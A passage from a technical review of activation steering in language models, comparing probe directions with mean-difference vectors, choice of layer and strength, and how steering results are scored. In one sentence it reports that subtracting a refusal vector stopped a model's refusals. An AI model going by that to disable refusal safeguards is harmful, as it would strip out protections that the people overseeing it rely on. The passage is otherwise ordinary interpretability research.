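Here Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀ is the mean difference. The terms that are quadratic in h cancel because the two classes share Σ, which leaves a linear classifier with weights proportional to Σ⁻¹Δμ. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ lowers the weight on directions in which each class spreads widely and raises it where each class is tightly bunched. Any direction w separates the classes by

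d′ = w·Δμ / √(wᵀΣw)

standard deviations, and its AUROC is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

A two-dimensional example shows how much the directions for reading and steering can differ. Let Δμ = (1, 1) and Σ = diag(1, 0.01). Both coordinates rise by 1 on average when the concept is present, but the standard deviation within each class is 1 for the first coordinate and only 0.1 for the second. Suppose behaviour depends only on the first coordinate.

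| Direction | Proportional to | AUROC | Change in behaviour per unit step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best classifier | (1, 100) | Almost exactly 1 | 0.01 |
| Mean difference | (1, 1) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| First coordinate alone | (1, 0) | 0.76 | 1.00 |

In this example, directions that are better for reading the concept are worse for steering. The classifier relies almost entirely on the second coordinate because that coordinate is less noisy, so a step along the classifier's direction hardly changes the first. Matching the effect of the mean difference would require a step about 71 times as long, which would move the second coordinate by about 700 of its standard deviations.

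The example assumes that behaviour depends on the noisy coordinate. If behaviour depended on the second coordinate instead, a unit step along the classifier's direction would change it by almost 1, and a unit step along the mean difference would still change it by 0.71. The algebra therefore shows that the two directions can differ, but only an experiment can show which one steers a real model better.

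There is still some reason to prefer the mean difference. When a concept goes from absent to present, the average activation moves by Δμ, so steering along Δμ imitates a change that occurs in the input to later layers in ordinary text. A classifier's weights are trained to tell the two cases apart, and some of them may only cancel noise. However, the mean difference also includes everything else that differs between the two sets of texts, such as their length or topic.

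### Comparing directions at equal side effect

Sadeghi and Becker tested this in three models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. Earlier studies had mostly compared a probe with the mean difference at some chosen strength. Sadeghi and Becker built a range of directions between the two:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

Here I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive number. The direction is close to the classifier's when λ is small, and approaches the mean difference as λI becomes much larger than Σ. In the two-dimensional example, λ = 1 is a compromise, giving an AUROC of 0.98 and moving behaviour by 0.45. Real activations need some λ because they have thousands of dimensions, and Σ has no inverse when it is estimated from fewer examples than dimensions. The paper measures λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension.

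They tested steering on two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment. For truthfulness, they used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and measured how much steering raised the log-probability of the true answer relative to the strongest false one. For sentiment, they added the words "Overall, the experience was" to Yelp reviews and measured the shift from negative to positive words. They tried each direction at six strengths, then interpolated between the results to compare the directions at the same small side effect on neutral sentences.

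In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for reading was not the best for steering. Reading was most accurate at λ between τ and 3τ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, which fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering was strongest at λ between 10τ and 316τ, much nearer the mean difference. The table shows the steering effect of the direction at λ = τ as a percentage of the mean difference's effect. In the "matched" runs, the researchers read and steered the model on texts of the same form.

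| Concept | Model | Original texts | Matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 21% | 29% |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 25% | 19% |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 64% | 130% |
| Sentiment | Llama | 76% | 22% |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 79% | 34% |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 100% | 54% |

Steering Llama or Qwen for truthfulness along a good probe's direction produced only 19% to 29% of the effect of steering along the mean difference, so a researcher who tried only the probe might well have reported a failure. In Gemma, the probe produced 130% of the mean difference's effect. This seems to be more because the mean difference was weaker than because the probe was better, since the mean difference's effect fell by two thirds when the researchers removed an instruction from the prompt.

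The loss is much smaller than in the two-dimensional example, where the classifier direction had about 1.4% of the mean difference's effect. Real probe directions still pointed partly along the mean difference, with cosines of 0.25 to 0.46, and the limit on side effects allowed a push 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard. If only the part of a push along the mean difference changes behaviour, the cosine and the strength of the push determine how well each direction should steer. Predictions made this way put the best steering directions in the right place in all six cases, but some of the predicted sizes were wrong.

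Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model. In 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best reading directions were. The exception was an early layer of Llama where the mean difference did not steer truthfulness. The two groups of best directions overlapped in only four of the 59 cases. The result also held when they rotated activations towards the direction instead of adding it, in the four combinations where rotation could produce the same side effect.

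The exact position of the best steering direction was less consistent. In the original runs, an intermediate direction steered sentiment 27% to 56% more strongly than the mean difference. With matched texts, this advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen. For truthfulness, it appeared only at some layers. The experiments are therefore evidence against steering along the best probe, but they do not give a general rule for finding the best replacement.

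A direction can also steer well even when it detects the concept poorly, as in Gemma. Gemma's mean difference had an AUROC of only 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, yet steering with it changed the outputs about as much as the mean differences did in the other models. According to Sadeghi and Becker, most of its length lies along directions that have little to do with the concept, which add noise to the reading but don't stop the steering from working.

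All these effects are changes in probabilities under weak steering. At the main layer, steering with the mean difference multiplied the odds of the true answer against the most likely alternative by about 1.4 to 1.8, which may not change the model's answer. The probes were also calculated with the formula above, not trained, and a trained probe can learn a somewhat different direction when there are more dimensions than examples.

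### Carrying directions from one model to another

If reading and steering depend on different directions, one kind of direction might be more similar across models than the other. To check, Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the activations of each pair of models on 12,800 neutral texts, without concept labels. A steering direction v is a displacement, so the map M from model A to model B turns it into Mv. A probe with weights w scores A's activation h_A as w·h_A, so transferring it to B requires the map N from B to A. Replacing h_A with Nh_B gives the new weights Nᵀw.

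Probes kept 81% to 91% of the target model's own above-chance AUROC. Mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the target's own steering effect, a lower share than the probe's in 11 of 12 cases. This suggests that a controlling direction depends more on the particular model than a readable one does, but the evidence is fairly weak. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so a probe near that limit can lose much of its separation but little AUROC. When the researchers compared separations (d′) instead, probes transferred better in 9 of 12 cases. The maps also fitted the concept texts less well than the neutral texts, which may have hurt the steering directions. Nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by thresholds the researchers had fixed in advance.

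Sentiment directions that the researchers transferred from Llama and Qwen into Gemma were nearly perpendicular to Gemma's own mean-difference direction, with cosines of −0.17 and −0.02. The transferred directions still steered Gemma 72% and 70% as strongly as its own did. One concept can evidently have several quite different steering directions, so failure to steer along one is only weak evidence that the others would fail.

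### Abstention on PopQA

The abstention result mentioned earlier comes from the same study, which used PopQA, a set of factual questions such as who directed a given film. Sadeghi and Becker asked each model 4,000 questions, allowed it to reply "I don't know", and collected its most likely answer and five random samples. They called an error uncertain if all six answers failed and at most two samples repeated the most likely answer, and confident if at least four did.

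They then steered along the mean difference between questions with no correct answer among the six and questions with at least one. The table shows how many percentage points abstention rose at the same level of side effect.

| Questions and direction | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors, mean difference | 44 | 30 | 18 |
| Uncertain errors, probe | 32 | 28 | 18 |
| Uncertain errors, random direction | 7 | 9 | 1 |
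| Confident errors, mean difference | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Correct answers, mean difference | 7 | 3 | 1 |

The probe did clearly worse than the mean difference only in Llama, so choosing the wrong one of the two would not have caused a failure here. The concept may be unusually easy to steer. The model already abstained on between 68% and 92% of the questions without a correct answer, so the direction largely separates declining from answering correctly, and it is not very surprising that steering along it makes the model decline.

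Steering barely raised abstention on confident errors. At four times the strength, it raised abstention on these errors by 40 points in Llama, but also by 33 points on questions the model had answered correctly. The direction controls how readily the model abstains, and making it abstain when it repeats the same wrong answer takes nearly as much steering as when it is right. Steering also hardly ever turned an error into a correct answer, as one would expect if it changes how readily the model answers but not what it can recall.

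The probe was useful for deciding when to steer. The researchers applied the mean difference only to questions that the probe flagged, and compared this with steering every question more gently, so that both methods lost the same number of correct answers. Steering only the flagged questions raised abstention on uncertain errors by 29 points in Llama, 25 in Qwen and 17 in Gemma, compared with 25, 12 and 15 for steering every question. Flagging questions by the model's uncertainty about its first word worked about as well, so the probe was not essential.

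### Reading and steering on AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) went beyond truthfulness, sentiment and "unknown" to compare methods on 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. The concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, came from automatic descriptions of sparse autoencoder features. For each concept, a larger model wrote 72 responses that included it, and the researchers paired these with 72 ordinary responses to build the directions.

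To test steering, the researchers gave the model everyday instructions and pushed it towards the concept. A judge model rated each response 0, 1 or 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a response that scores 0 on any of them scores 0 overall. For each concept, the researchers tried 14 steering strengths, chose the one that scored best on half of the instructions and reported its score on the other half.

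| Method | Reading (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by how well it reads | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

Across these methods, how accurately a direction detects a concept poorly predicts how well it steers. The mean difference and the probe detected concepts equally well, but the mean difference scored more than twice as high at steering. Selecting autoencoder features by how well they detect the concept raised their AUROC by 0.22 but made steering slightly worse. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains one vector both to detect the concept and to make responses containing it more probable. It steered more than twice as well as the mean difference.

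In AxBench, telling the model to include a concept worked far better than any steering vector, so the model could produce these concepts. Since a prompt works only by changing activations, the probe's score of 0.098 must reflect a poor intervention.

We can't assume this holds for all concepts. A model writing about a bridge on request is different from a model acting on its own estimate that a question has no answer, and AxBench does not test whether a model uses a concept without being asked to. Concepts were also easy to read on this benchmark, where a classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of 0.914.

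### How far the steering scores have risen since

Better vectors have closed much of the gap between steering and prompting. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) trained steering methods to imitate prompting. They ran the model with and without an instruction to show the concept, then fitted a vector so that adding it reproduced the activations the instruction had caused. They also trained vectors to make responses with the concept more probable, much as ReFT-r1 does. The scores below are for layer 20, except in the two rows labelled otherwise.

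| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Fixed vector trained on responses | 0.504 | 0.633 |
| Fixed vector trained to imitate prompting | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| Imitating prompting at all layers, with a separate strength for each token | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| Prompting, no steering | 0.731 | 1.075 |

The first three methods all add one fixed vector at one layer, so the choice of vector must account for most of the difference between them. On the 9B model, a better vector scored nearly three times as high as the mean difference. This supports the wrong-direction argument more strongly than the comparison with probes does, because here the mean difference was itself the poor choice. But no training method was best on both models. Training the vector to imitate prompting was clearly best on the 9B model but scored lower than training on responses on the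 2B model.

A test on personality traits also gave a mixed result. It compared a vector trained to imitate prompting with the mean-difference vector at the same level of coherence. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average score for evil, sycophantic and hallucinating responses was 89.0 with the trained vector and 49.8 with the mean difference. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the trained vector scored slightly lower, at 71.6 compared with 74.8.

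The highest scores in the table came from steering every layer and varying the strength from token to token, so they reflect more than the choice of direction. On the 2B model, some of the improvement over prompting came with a loss of relevance to the instruction. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports similar scores for Gemma 2 2B, 0.867 for what the paper calls a shift adapter and 0.914 for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that makes small changes to the model's weights. Its training set-up differed, so the scores are only roughly comparable.

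Steering with autoencoders has improved through better choice of features, which fits the explanation that earlier attempts used the wrong direction. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) selects features by their effect on the model's output rather than by how strongly they respond to the concept in the input. On Gemma 2 9B, this nearly tripled the scores that Wu and colleagues had reported for autoencoders.

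### Failures that already used the mean difference

The usual argument, that researchers steered along a probe when they should have used the mean difference, cannot explain several of the failures in the previous section. Walsh and Barkett steered bets with a mean difference, the triage experiment used the mean difference between caught and missed hazards, and Liu tried both mean differences and probe weights on wrong medical answers without a reliable gain from either.

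Steering with a mean difference can change a model's decisions. In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) had five models label each step of their work with a heading such as "Reasoning" or "Code". They subtracted the average activation at the tool headings from the average at the reasoning headings, and added the result whenever the model was about to write a heading. On maths problems, this reduced Llama 3.1 70B's tool calls from 3.53 to 0.82 per problem, while its accuracy fell from 67.5% to 63.2%. Removing the component along this direction raised the number of calls to 4.31.

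The vector in that experiment contrasts two actions, reasoning and calling a tool, at the moment the model chooses between them, whereas the betting vector contrasts two situations, a paper loss and a realised one. If the size of Gemma's bets does not depend on which situation it is in, a better estimate of the same contrast will not help to steer them.

One proposed explanation is that some mean differences fail because they do not line up with the model's output. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measured how well concepts could be read from an intermediate layer using the output matrix, for 24 pairs of categories. Steering Llama 8B between continents, which were easy to read this way, changed the probability of the target answer by 0.77, whereas steering with concepts related to odd and even numbers, which were hard to read, typically changed it by less than 0.01. But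 steering does not always require this alignment, since *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes vectors that made models perform a task with over 90% accuracy although the logit lens produced nothing coherent from them. Those vectors worked in early layers, so later layers could turn them into an answer.

The argument that the wrong direction was used is hardest to defend when researchers have also trained the steering vector directly. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (*On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, 2026) built a 3-million-parameter transformer to solve puzzles that involve combining six numbers to reach a target, with backtracking allowed after a dead end. Probes on the activations could predict whether an attempt would succeed, with an AUROC of about 0.94 near the end. The researchers then steered the model with probe weights, mean differences, and vectors they had optimised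 to make a correct final answer more likely. They varied the layer, the part of the network, the token position and the strength, but no direction consistently improved the model's reasoning.

The model is very small, so the result may not carry over to language models of ordinary size. A simpler explanation for the failure is that the right next step differs from puzzle to puzzle, so one fixed vector cannot specify which numbers to combine, however accurately it marks success. The same may apply to the medical errors Liu studied, where the only intervention that raised accuracy computed a different correction for each activation.

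A vector's failure to steer a model always leaves open the possibility that the right vector is still undiscovered. The obvious test is to train a vector for the desired behaviour, as Heyman and Vandeputte did, and as Nwadike and colleagues did. If even a well-trained vector fails, a poor choice of direction is an unlikely explanation, at least for fixed vectors at that site. A success is harder to interpret, because training may find a vector that produces the behaviour without involving the concept. For example, training a vector to raise Gemma's bets would probably work, but it would not show that the difference between paper and realised losses influences how much Gemma bets.

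## Steering method: layer, position, strength and scoring

An experimenter with a good concept direction still has to choose a layer, one or more token positions, a strength and a way of scoring the output. A poor choice of any of these can make a direction seem ineffective when it does control behaviour. For example, Walsh and Barkett steered Gemma's bets at one layer and one token, so either choice could explain their null result.

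### Layers where the output matrix can read the answer

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, cited earlier for its contrast between continents and odd and even numbers, mainly concerns the choice of layer. The paper turns the logit lens into a score for each layer. It takes N prompts that each have a one-token correct answer tᵢ, passes the residual-stream vector hᵢ at layer ℓ through the model's final normalisation and output matrix W, and counts how often the correct token comes out on top:

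A(ℓ) = (number of prompts where the top token of W·norm(hᵢ) is tᵢ) / N

The main tests used Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, numbered 0 to 25. The prompts came from five families, including sums, capitals and countries, and sequences such as the months. In each family, the experimenter chose one answer, such as "November", and computed the mean difference between prompts with that answer and all the others. Adding this vector to the other prompts should make "November" more probable.

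Lens accuracy was zero up to layer 15 in every family and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. Steering followed a similar pattern. At layer 13, the middle of the network, steering changed the target's probability by 0.006 in arithmetic and by 0.000 in the other four families. In the three families tabulated for all four models (Gemma, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B), the rank correlation between lens accuracy and steering effect across layers was 0.66 to 0.93. Part of the correlation arises because both quantities rise with depth. With layer number held constant, the pooled correlation in Gemma was 0.51.

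Steering at a late layer probably works if the added vector d points towards the target token, because little computation remains and d changes the token scores by roughly W·d. At an earlier layer, the remaining layers can transform the vector or outweigh it. In one demonstration, a vector meant to replace London with Paris had no effect on Gemma at layer 13, but at layer 22 it made the model place Big Ben in "the heart of Paris, France".

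A trained probe classified more than 93% of prompts correctly at every layer from 0 to 25, including early layers where steering did nothing, so this kind of probe accuracy is a poor guide to which layers to steer. It doesn't establish that the concept was clearly readable from layer 0, because the high accuracy may reflect unequal group sizes. The paper's description suggests that the probe separated the same two groups as the steering vector. If so, always guessing "other" would score 97.7% on the sequence prompts, because only 10 of the 433 had the target answer. The same guess would score 90% on geography and 88% on arithmetic.

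The table shows how much steering raised the target's probability in Gemma under different rules for choosing the layer. The lens rule excludes the final layer, where the lens behaves oddly.

| Prompts | Best layer found by search | Highest lens accuracy | Always the second-to-last layer | Highest probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.004 |
| Word changes | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.243 | not tested |
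| Analogies | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.149 | not tested |
| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.113 |
| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.066 | 0.034 |

Steering at the probe's best layer gave 87% of the best result in arithmetic, so the paper's claim that it has almost no effect is true only of sequences. The layers selected using the lens worked well, but always steering at the second-to-last layer would have worked nearly as well.

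The paper also ran the lens on two non-transformer language models, Mamba 1.4B and RWKV 1.6B. Lens accuracy again stayed at zero for most of the network and rose in the last quarter. Neither model was steered, so these results support the claim about where answers become visible but not the claim about where steering works.

Steering can work even when the answer is unreadable, as the early-layer vectors in *Steerable but Not Decodable* showed. The lens rule is suitable only when the vector should make one particular next token more likely. It would not have helped Walsh and Barkett much, because a direction for "realised loss" does not point towards any particular number. Later layers would have to turn it into a bet, which they could not do if the vector were added at a very late layer.

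### The layer where a probe reads best

In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) steered emotion in three models that accept text, audio and images, and found the most effective layers somewhat earlier. They built a direction for each emotion from the mean difference between emotional and neutral inputs, steered one layer at a time, and had a separate classifier rate the emotion of the generated text. To measure reading, they trained probes on audio or images and tested them on text.

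| Model | Layers | Best layer for reading | Best layer for steering | Correlation across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 28 | 27 | 20 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 | 0.36 |

The researchers decided before testing that reading and steering would count as separate if their correlation across layers was below 0.30 or their peaks were at least five layers apart. All three models met only the second criterion. Reading and steering were therefore moderately related across layers, and the distance between their peaks may exaggerate the difference. In Qwen, probe accuracy had already reached 95% of its maximum by layer 20, where steering worked best, so choosing the earliest layer with nearly maximal accuracy would have worked well for steering.

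Layer 27 is also Qwen's last, so a vector added after it can change the scores for the next token, but no later layer processes it and no later token can retrieve it through attention. That is a serious limitation when the aim is to change the tone of up to 80 generated tokens. In Qwen, the emotion words entered the logit lens's top 50 candidates at about layer 23, a few layers after the steering peak. By contrast, *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* found effective steering only once the answer was visible, but it measured the probability of a single token. The best layer probably depends on whether the behaviour is one word or a whole passage.

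Wang and colleagues recommend steering between about half and three quarters of the way through a network, because steering peaked between 48% and 74% of the depth in all three models. This is weak evidence, because three layers chosen at random would fall within a band that narrow about one time in six.

They also proposed a formula for the best layer:

steering effect ∝ max(0, probe accuracy − θ) × max(0, layers remaining − τ)

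The formula is based on the idea that the model must already represent the concept at the steered layer, and that enough layers must remain to act on it. It correctly gave layer 20 for Qwen, but it gave layer 16 for Phi-4, where steering peaked at 15, and layer 10 for MiniCPM, where it peaked at 19. The researchers fitted θ and τ separately to each model's steering results, so the results for Qwen and Phi-4 are not really predictions, and the formula missed on MiniCPM despite having two adjustable parameters. MiniCPM is a doubtful case, though, because its steering peak may be little more than the highest point of a nearly flat curve. Steering four of its layers towards joy raised the classifier's score by only 0.02, with a confidence interval that included zero, compared with 0.55 in Qwen and 0.42 in Phi-4.

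### One token or many, one layer or several

Attention lets each token take information from the tokens before it. If a researcher steers only the last token of a prompt, the earlier tokens keep their original vectors, and later layers can retrieve the original information from them. For example, if the prompt describes a paper loss, the tokens that mention the loss still encode it as a paper loss. Steering every token prevents this but usually has larger side effects.

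Long outputs are also harder to steer from the last prompt token, because steering there acts directly on the first generated token and reaches the rest only through attention to that position. Wang and colleagues instead steered the end of the prompt and every generated token. This may be one reason their vectors changed whole descriptions, but they did not test the same vector at a single token.

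The position where researchers collect activations may matter less. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built vectors from seven kinds of prompt. For some, they recorded activations at an answer token already in the text, and for others, at the end of a prompt with no answer. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but no kind of prompt clearly produced better steering.

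Steering several layers at once often works better than steering one, but the comparison is easy to misread. The table shows the change in the classifier's joy score for Qwen over 30 prompts, when each steered layer receives a push equal to 12% of the activation's length.

| Layers steered | Change in joy score | 95% interval | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 | +0.55 | +0.39 to +0.69 | −0.10 |
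| 18 | +0.15 | 0.00 to +0.31 | −0.07 |
| 27 | +0.02 | −0.08 to +0.13 | +0.02 |

Wang and colleagues report that steering at the best four layers had 26 times the effect of steering at the best reading layer. Between single layers the ratio is about seven, and it is unstable because the effect at layer 27, the reading layer, is indistinguishable from zero. Steering at four layers had between three and four times the effect of steering at layer 18 alone, which is roughly what we would expect if the layers' effects simply added up. In tests of 12 pairs of layers, the joint effect exceeded the sum of the separate effects for 8 pairs with joy and 7 with anger. For sadness, 6 of the 12 pairs did worse than the best single layer. It is therefore reasonable to try steering at more layers after a null result, but a fair test would compare the options when their side effects are equal.

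### How hard to push

The size of a push means little without the size of the activation it changes. Activations usually grow longer through the network, so a push of 50 might be half the length of an activation at one layer and a tenth at another. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by scaling each push to the activation:

h ← h + α‖h‖v

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the activation and v has length 1, so α = 0.12 always means 12%.

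Large pushes do damage partly because transformers rescale each vector to a standard length before a layer processes it. If v is perpendicular to h, rescaling shrinks the original activation to 1/√(1 + α²) of its former size, which is 99% at α = 0.12, 71% at α = 1 and 32% at α = 3. As α grows, the later layers receive nearly the same vector whatever the prompt. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* reports that in a test on Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, subtracting half the refusal vector stopped refusals, while subtracting twice the vector or more made the text break down into repetition.

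Steering along an imperfect direction can make the output incoherent before the concept appears. If a prompt's activation must move a distance D along some line to express the concept, and the steering vector makes an angle θ with that line, the vector must have length D/cos θ and will also move the activation sideways by D·tan θ. At a cosine of 0.9 the sideways movement is about half of D, but at a cosine of 0.25 it is nearly four times D. If the output becomes incoherent once the sideways movement exceeds some limit, a poorly aligned vector may have no useful strength. An experimenter who tries only a few strengths can then see no effect at one and incoherent output at the next.

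Some sideways movement helps steering, so treating all of it as waste is too simple. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, split steering vectors into a part along each prompt's own line and a sideways part, then gradually removed the sideways part. Outputs became more stable, as the simple picture predicts, but a stronger push was needed to make the concept appear, even though the part along the line had not changed.

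### When one vector does not suit every input

A fixed vector can also work on average but fail on many prompts. Braun and colleagues steered Llama 2 7B Chat towards 36 behaviours, using questions with two answers, only one of which showed the behaviour. On about a third of questions, steering made the intended answer less likely relative to the other. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

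Some algebra shows how this can happen. Let m(h) be the score of the intended answer minus the score of the other, and let g be the gradient of m, meaning the direction in which a small change to the activation raises m fastest. For a small push,

m(h + αv) − m(h) ≈ α g·v

The gradient depends on the prompt, because later layers respond differently to different inputs. A vector v helps on prompts where g·v is positive and hurts where it is negative. If effects across prompts were normally distributed and a third were negative, the average effect would be 0.43 standard deviations above zero. An experimenter with a small sample could easily miss that effect.

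Gao and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for why prompts respond differently to steering. For each prompt, they draw a line from its activation to the activation of a version that expresses the concept, and treat this line as the axis of a cylinder. A general steering vector points partly along the axis and partly sideways, at right angles to it. They hypothesise that some sideways directions bring out the concept sooner and others delay it, and that the helpful directions vary by prompt. The axis and the steering vector are not enough to identify them, because a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so many mixtures of concepts produce the same axis.

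The researchers tested this on Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B with 100 concepts. They recorded the strength at which each concept first appeared and checked whether prompts with similar axes needed similar strengths. For Gemma, they reported a correlation of −0.034. This fits the hypothesis, but noise in the judge that decided when a concept had appeared could also explain it. Any complicated function also has better and worse directions around a given point, so finding such directions is not strong evidence for a cylinder. The variation between prompts is well supported, but there is much less support for the specific geometry.

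Even if the hypothesis is right, it limits only what a researcher can infer from the axis and the vector. A method that uses the whole activation, as Liu's small correction network did, has more information.

### Which concepts steer

Braun and colleagues also found a way to predict which behaviours would steer reliably. They compared the activation difference for each pair of answers with the average difference. Behaviours whose differences pointed in similar directions had larger steering effects and fewer reversals. So did behaviours whose two classes lay far apart along the mean-difference line, relative to the spread within each class.

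High probe accuracy does not guarantee that two classes are well separated along the difference between their means. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun's (2025) master's thesis, illustrates a case where the classes overlap heavily along the mean difference but a linear classifier can separate them using another direction. The concept would be readable with a probe, but steering with the mean difference would be unreliable.

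Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the test to six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and 38 sets of multiple-choice questions on personality, truthfulness and safety. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

S = ‖μ‖² / (total variance of class 1 + total variance of class 0)

μ is the mean difference, and total variance is the sum of the variances in all dimensions. Steerability is the rise in the intended answer's relative score for each unit of μ added. Across all combinations of dataset and layer, S correlated with steerability at 0.69 to 0.82, depending on the model.

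Part of this correlation may come from the length of μ, which appears in S and also determines how big a push each unit of steering gives. Bhattarai and Alhanai checked this on the personality questions and found that S predicted steerability better than its numerator or denominator alone in all but one model, so length does not explain the whole correlation.

The logit-lens results raise a similar concern. Across 24 pairs of categories, the best lens accuracy predicted the best steering effect with correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. In Gemma 2 2B, though, the vector for continents had a length of 112.5 and the vector for odd and even only 13.9, which might explain why odd and even barely steered. A rough correction is possible because side effects grow with about the square of a small push. Strengthening the odd-even vector until its side effect matched that of the continents vector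 would raise its steering effect from 0.006 to about 0.03. The effect for continents, 0.20, would then be about six times as large instead of thirty. The correlation also comes partly from categories that the lens could not read at all and that did not steer. Among categories with lens accuracy above 0.1, it fell to about 0.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 2.8B but stayed above 0.8 in the three other models.

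#### Why separation might matter

Bhattarai and Alhanai suggest that clear separation helps because the mean difference is then closer to the model's true direction for the concept. They built artificial activations from a known direction plus many interfering ones. S had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the mean difference matched the known direction.

Much of this follows from sampling. With n examples in each class and independent noise, the expected cosine between the estimated and true directions is roughly

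1 / √(1 + 1/(nS))

For n = 400, the cosine is 0.89 if S is 0.01 and 0.53 if S is 0.001. But sampling noise is probably not the main problem in real models. Braun and colleagues found that vectors built from different samples of 200 to 500 examples of the same behaviour were almost identical, with cosines above 0.99. Steering still worked poorly for some behaviours, and more data would not have helped. It seems more likely that the examples of such a behaviour point in different directions, so their average suits few of them.

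#### Concepts and single cases

Liu's result, described earlier, is compatible with these findings because it concerns differences between prompts, while they concern differences between concepts. Liu's result was that the probe's confidence on a question did not predict whether steering would help on that question. In the simplest case, the gradient g is the same for every prompt, so a push always changes the answer's score by αg·v. The probe's confidence w·h still varies from prompt to prompt, but the steering effect does not, so confidence cannot predict where steering will work better. Between concepts, g·v does vary, and class separation can track it.

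In real models, g also changes with the prompt. The probe's score measures where an activation lies, which doesn't necessarily predict how later layers will respond when steering moves it. Similarly, a doctor may know that a drug works better for one disease than another but not which patients with the same disease it will help.

Liu's task was also a poor candidate for steering according to class separation, the measure that works across concepts. The overthinking probe's AUROC corresponds to classes only 0.63 standard deviations apart. However, Gao and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bas and Novak as evidence that separation measures do not consistently match steering results. Both studies that support separation used mean-difference vectors and multiple-choice answers, and neither varied the separation to test whether steerability changed with it.

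### Scoring the result

Scoring errors can also make a steering experiment appear to fail when the model has done what the experimenter wanted. In the logit-lens study, Mistral's tokenizer split each digit into a space marker and the digit, and the original code scored the marker as the answer. With this corrected, Mistral answered 64.5% of the arithmetic prompts correctly, and steering followed the same pattern across layers as in the other models. The phrase list in the triage study caused a similar problem.

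Steering makes such errors more likely because it changes the form of the output as well as its content. If strong steering garbles some answers and the experimenter discards those a program cannot parse, the remaining answers will tend to be the ones that steering affected least. The reported effect will then be too small, and it will not reflect the garbled answers.

Whether steering appears to work also depends on how it is scored. Bhattarai and Alhanai, like Braun and colleagues, measured the difference between the scores of two answer options, which can change even when the model's answer does not. If steering raises the probability of "yes" from 0.60 to 0.75, the score difference rises from 0.41 to 1.10, but a model that always gives its most probable answer would still say "yes" both times. An experimenter who counted answers would report no effect. Walsh and Barkett looked only at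 Gemma's answers, so they could have missed a real shift in its probabilities. Multiple-choice scores can also overstate the effect of steering, because they can include changes that would never show up in free text.

Free text has to be scored by a judge, and different judges can give different results. When Wang and colleagues steered Qwen towards anger, their classifier measured an effect of +0.17 on text prompts. When they generated text from 150 prompts and had GPT-5.5 rate it, the effect was +0.02. The two judges' ratings of individual texts had a rank correlation of 0.81 for joy but only 0.19 for anger, so whether Qwen appears steerable towards anger depends largely on the judge used.

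### Whether the method explanation can fail

Steering involves so many choices that a defender of the method explanation can always say another layer, strength or vector might have worked. This general claim can't be refuted, and it doesn't explain any particular failure.

Specific versions of the method explanation are easier to test. If Walsh and Barkett chose the wrong layer, the same vector should change the bets when applied at another layer, with equal side effects. If their steering was too weak, matching its strength to the natural difference between the two kinds of prompt should be enough. Each failed test should lower confidence that the method was to blame. If a concept's classes are well separated along the steering direction before steering, and steering still fails across many layers and strengths, that is stronger evidence against the method explanation than a failure on a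 concept like Liu's, where the separation was poor.

Copying whole activations can narrow the search further. If replacing the activation at some position with one from a text that expresses the concept doesn't change behaviour, a better vector that imitates the same difference at that position is unlikely to change it either. The grid-world agent was close to this case, as copying the full state redirected only a fifth of its moves.

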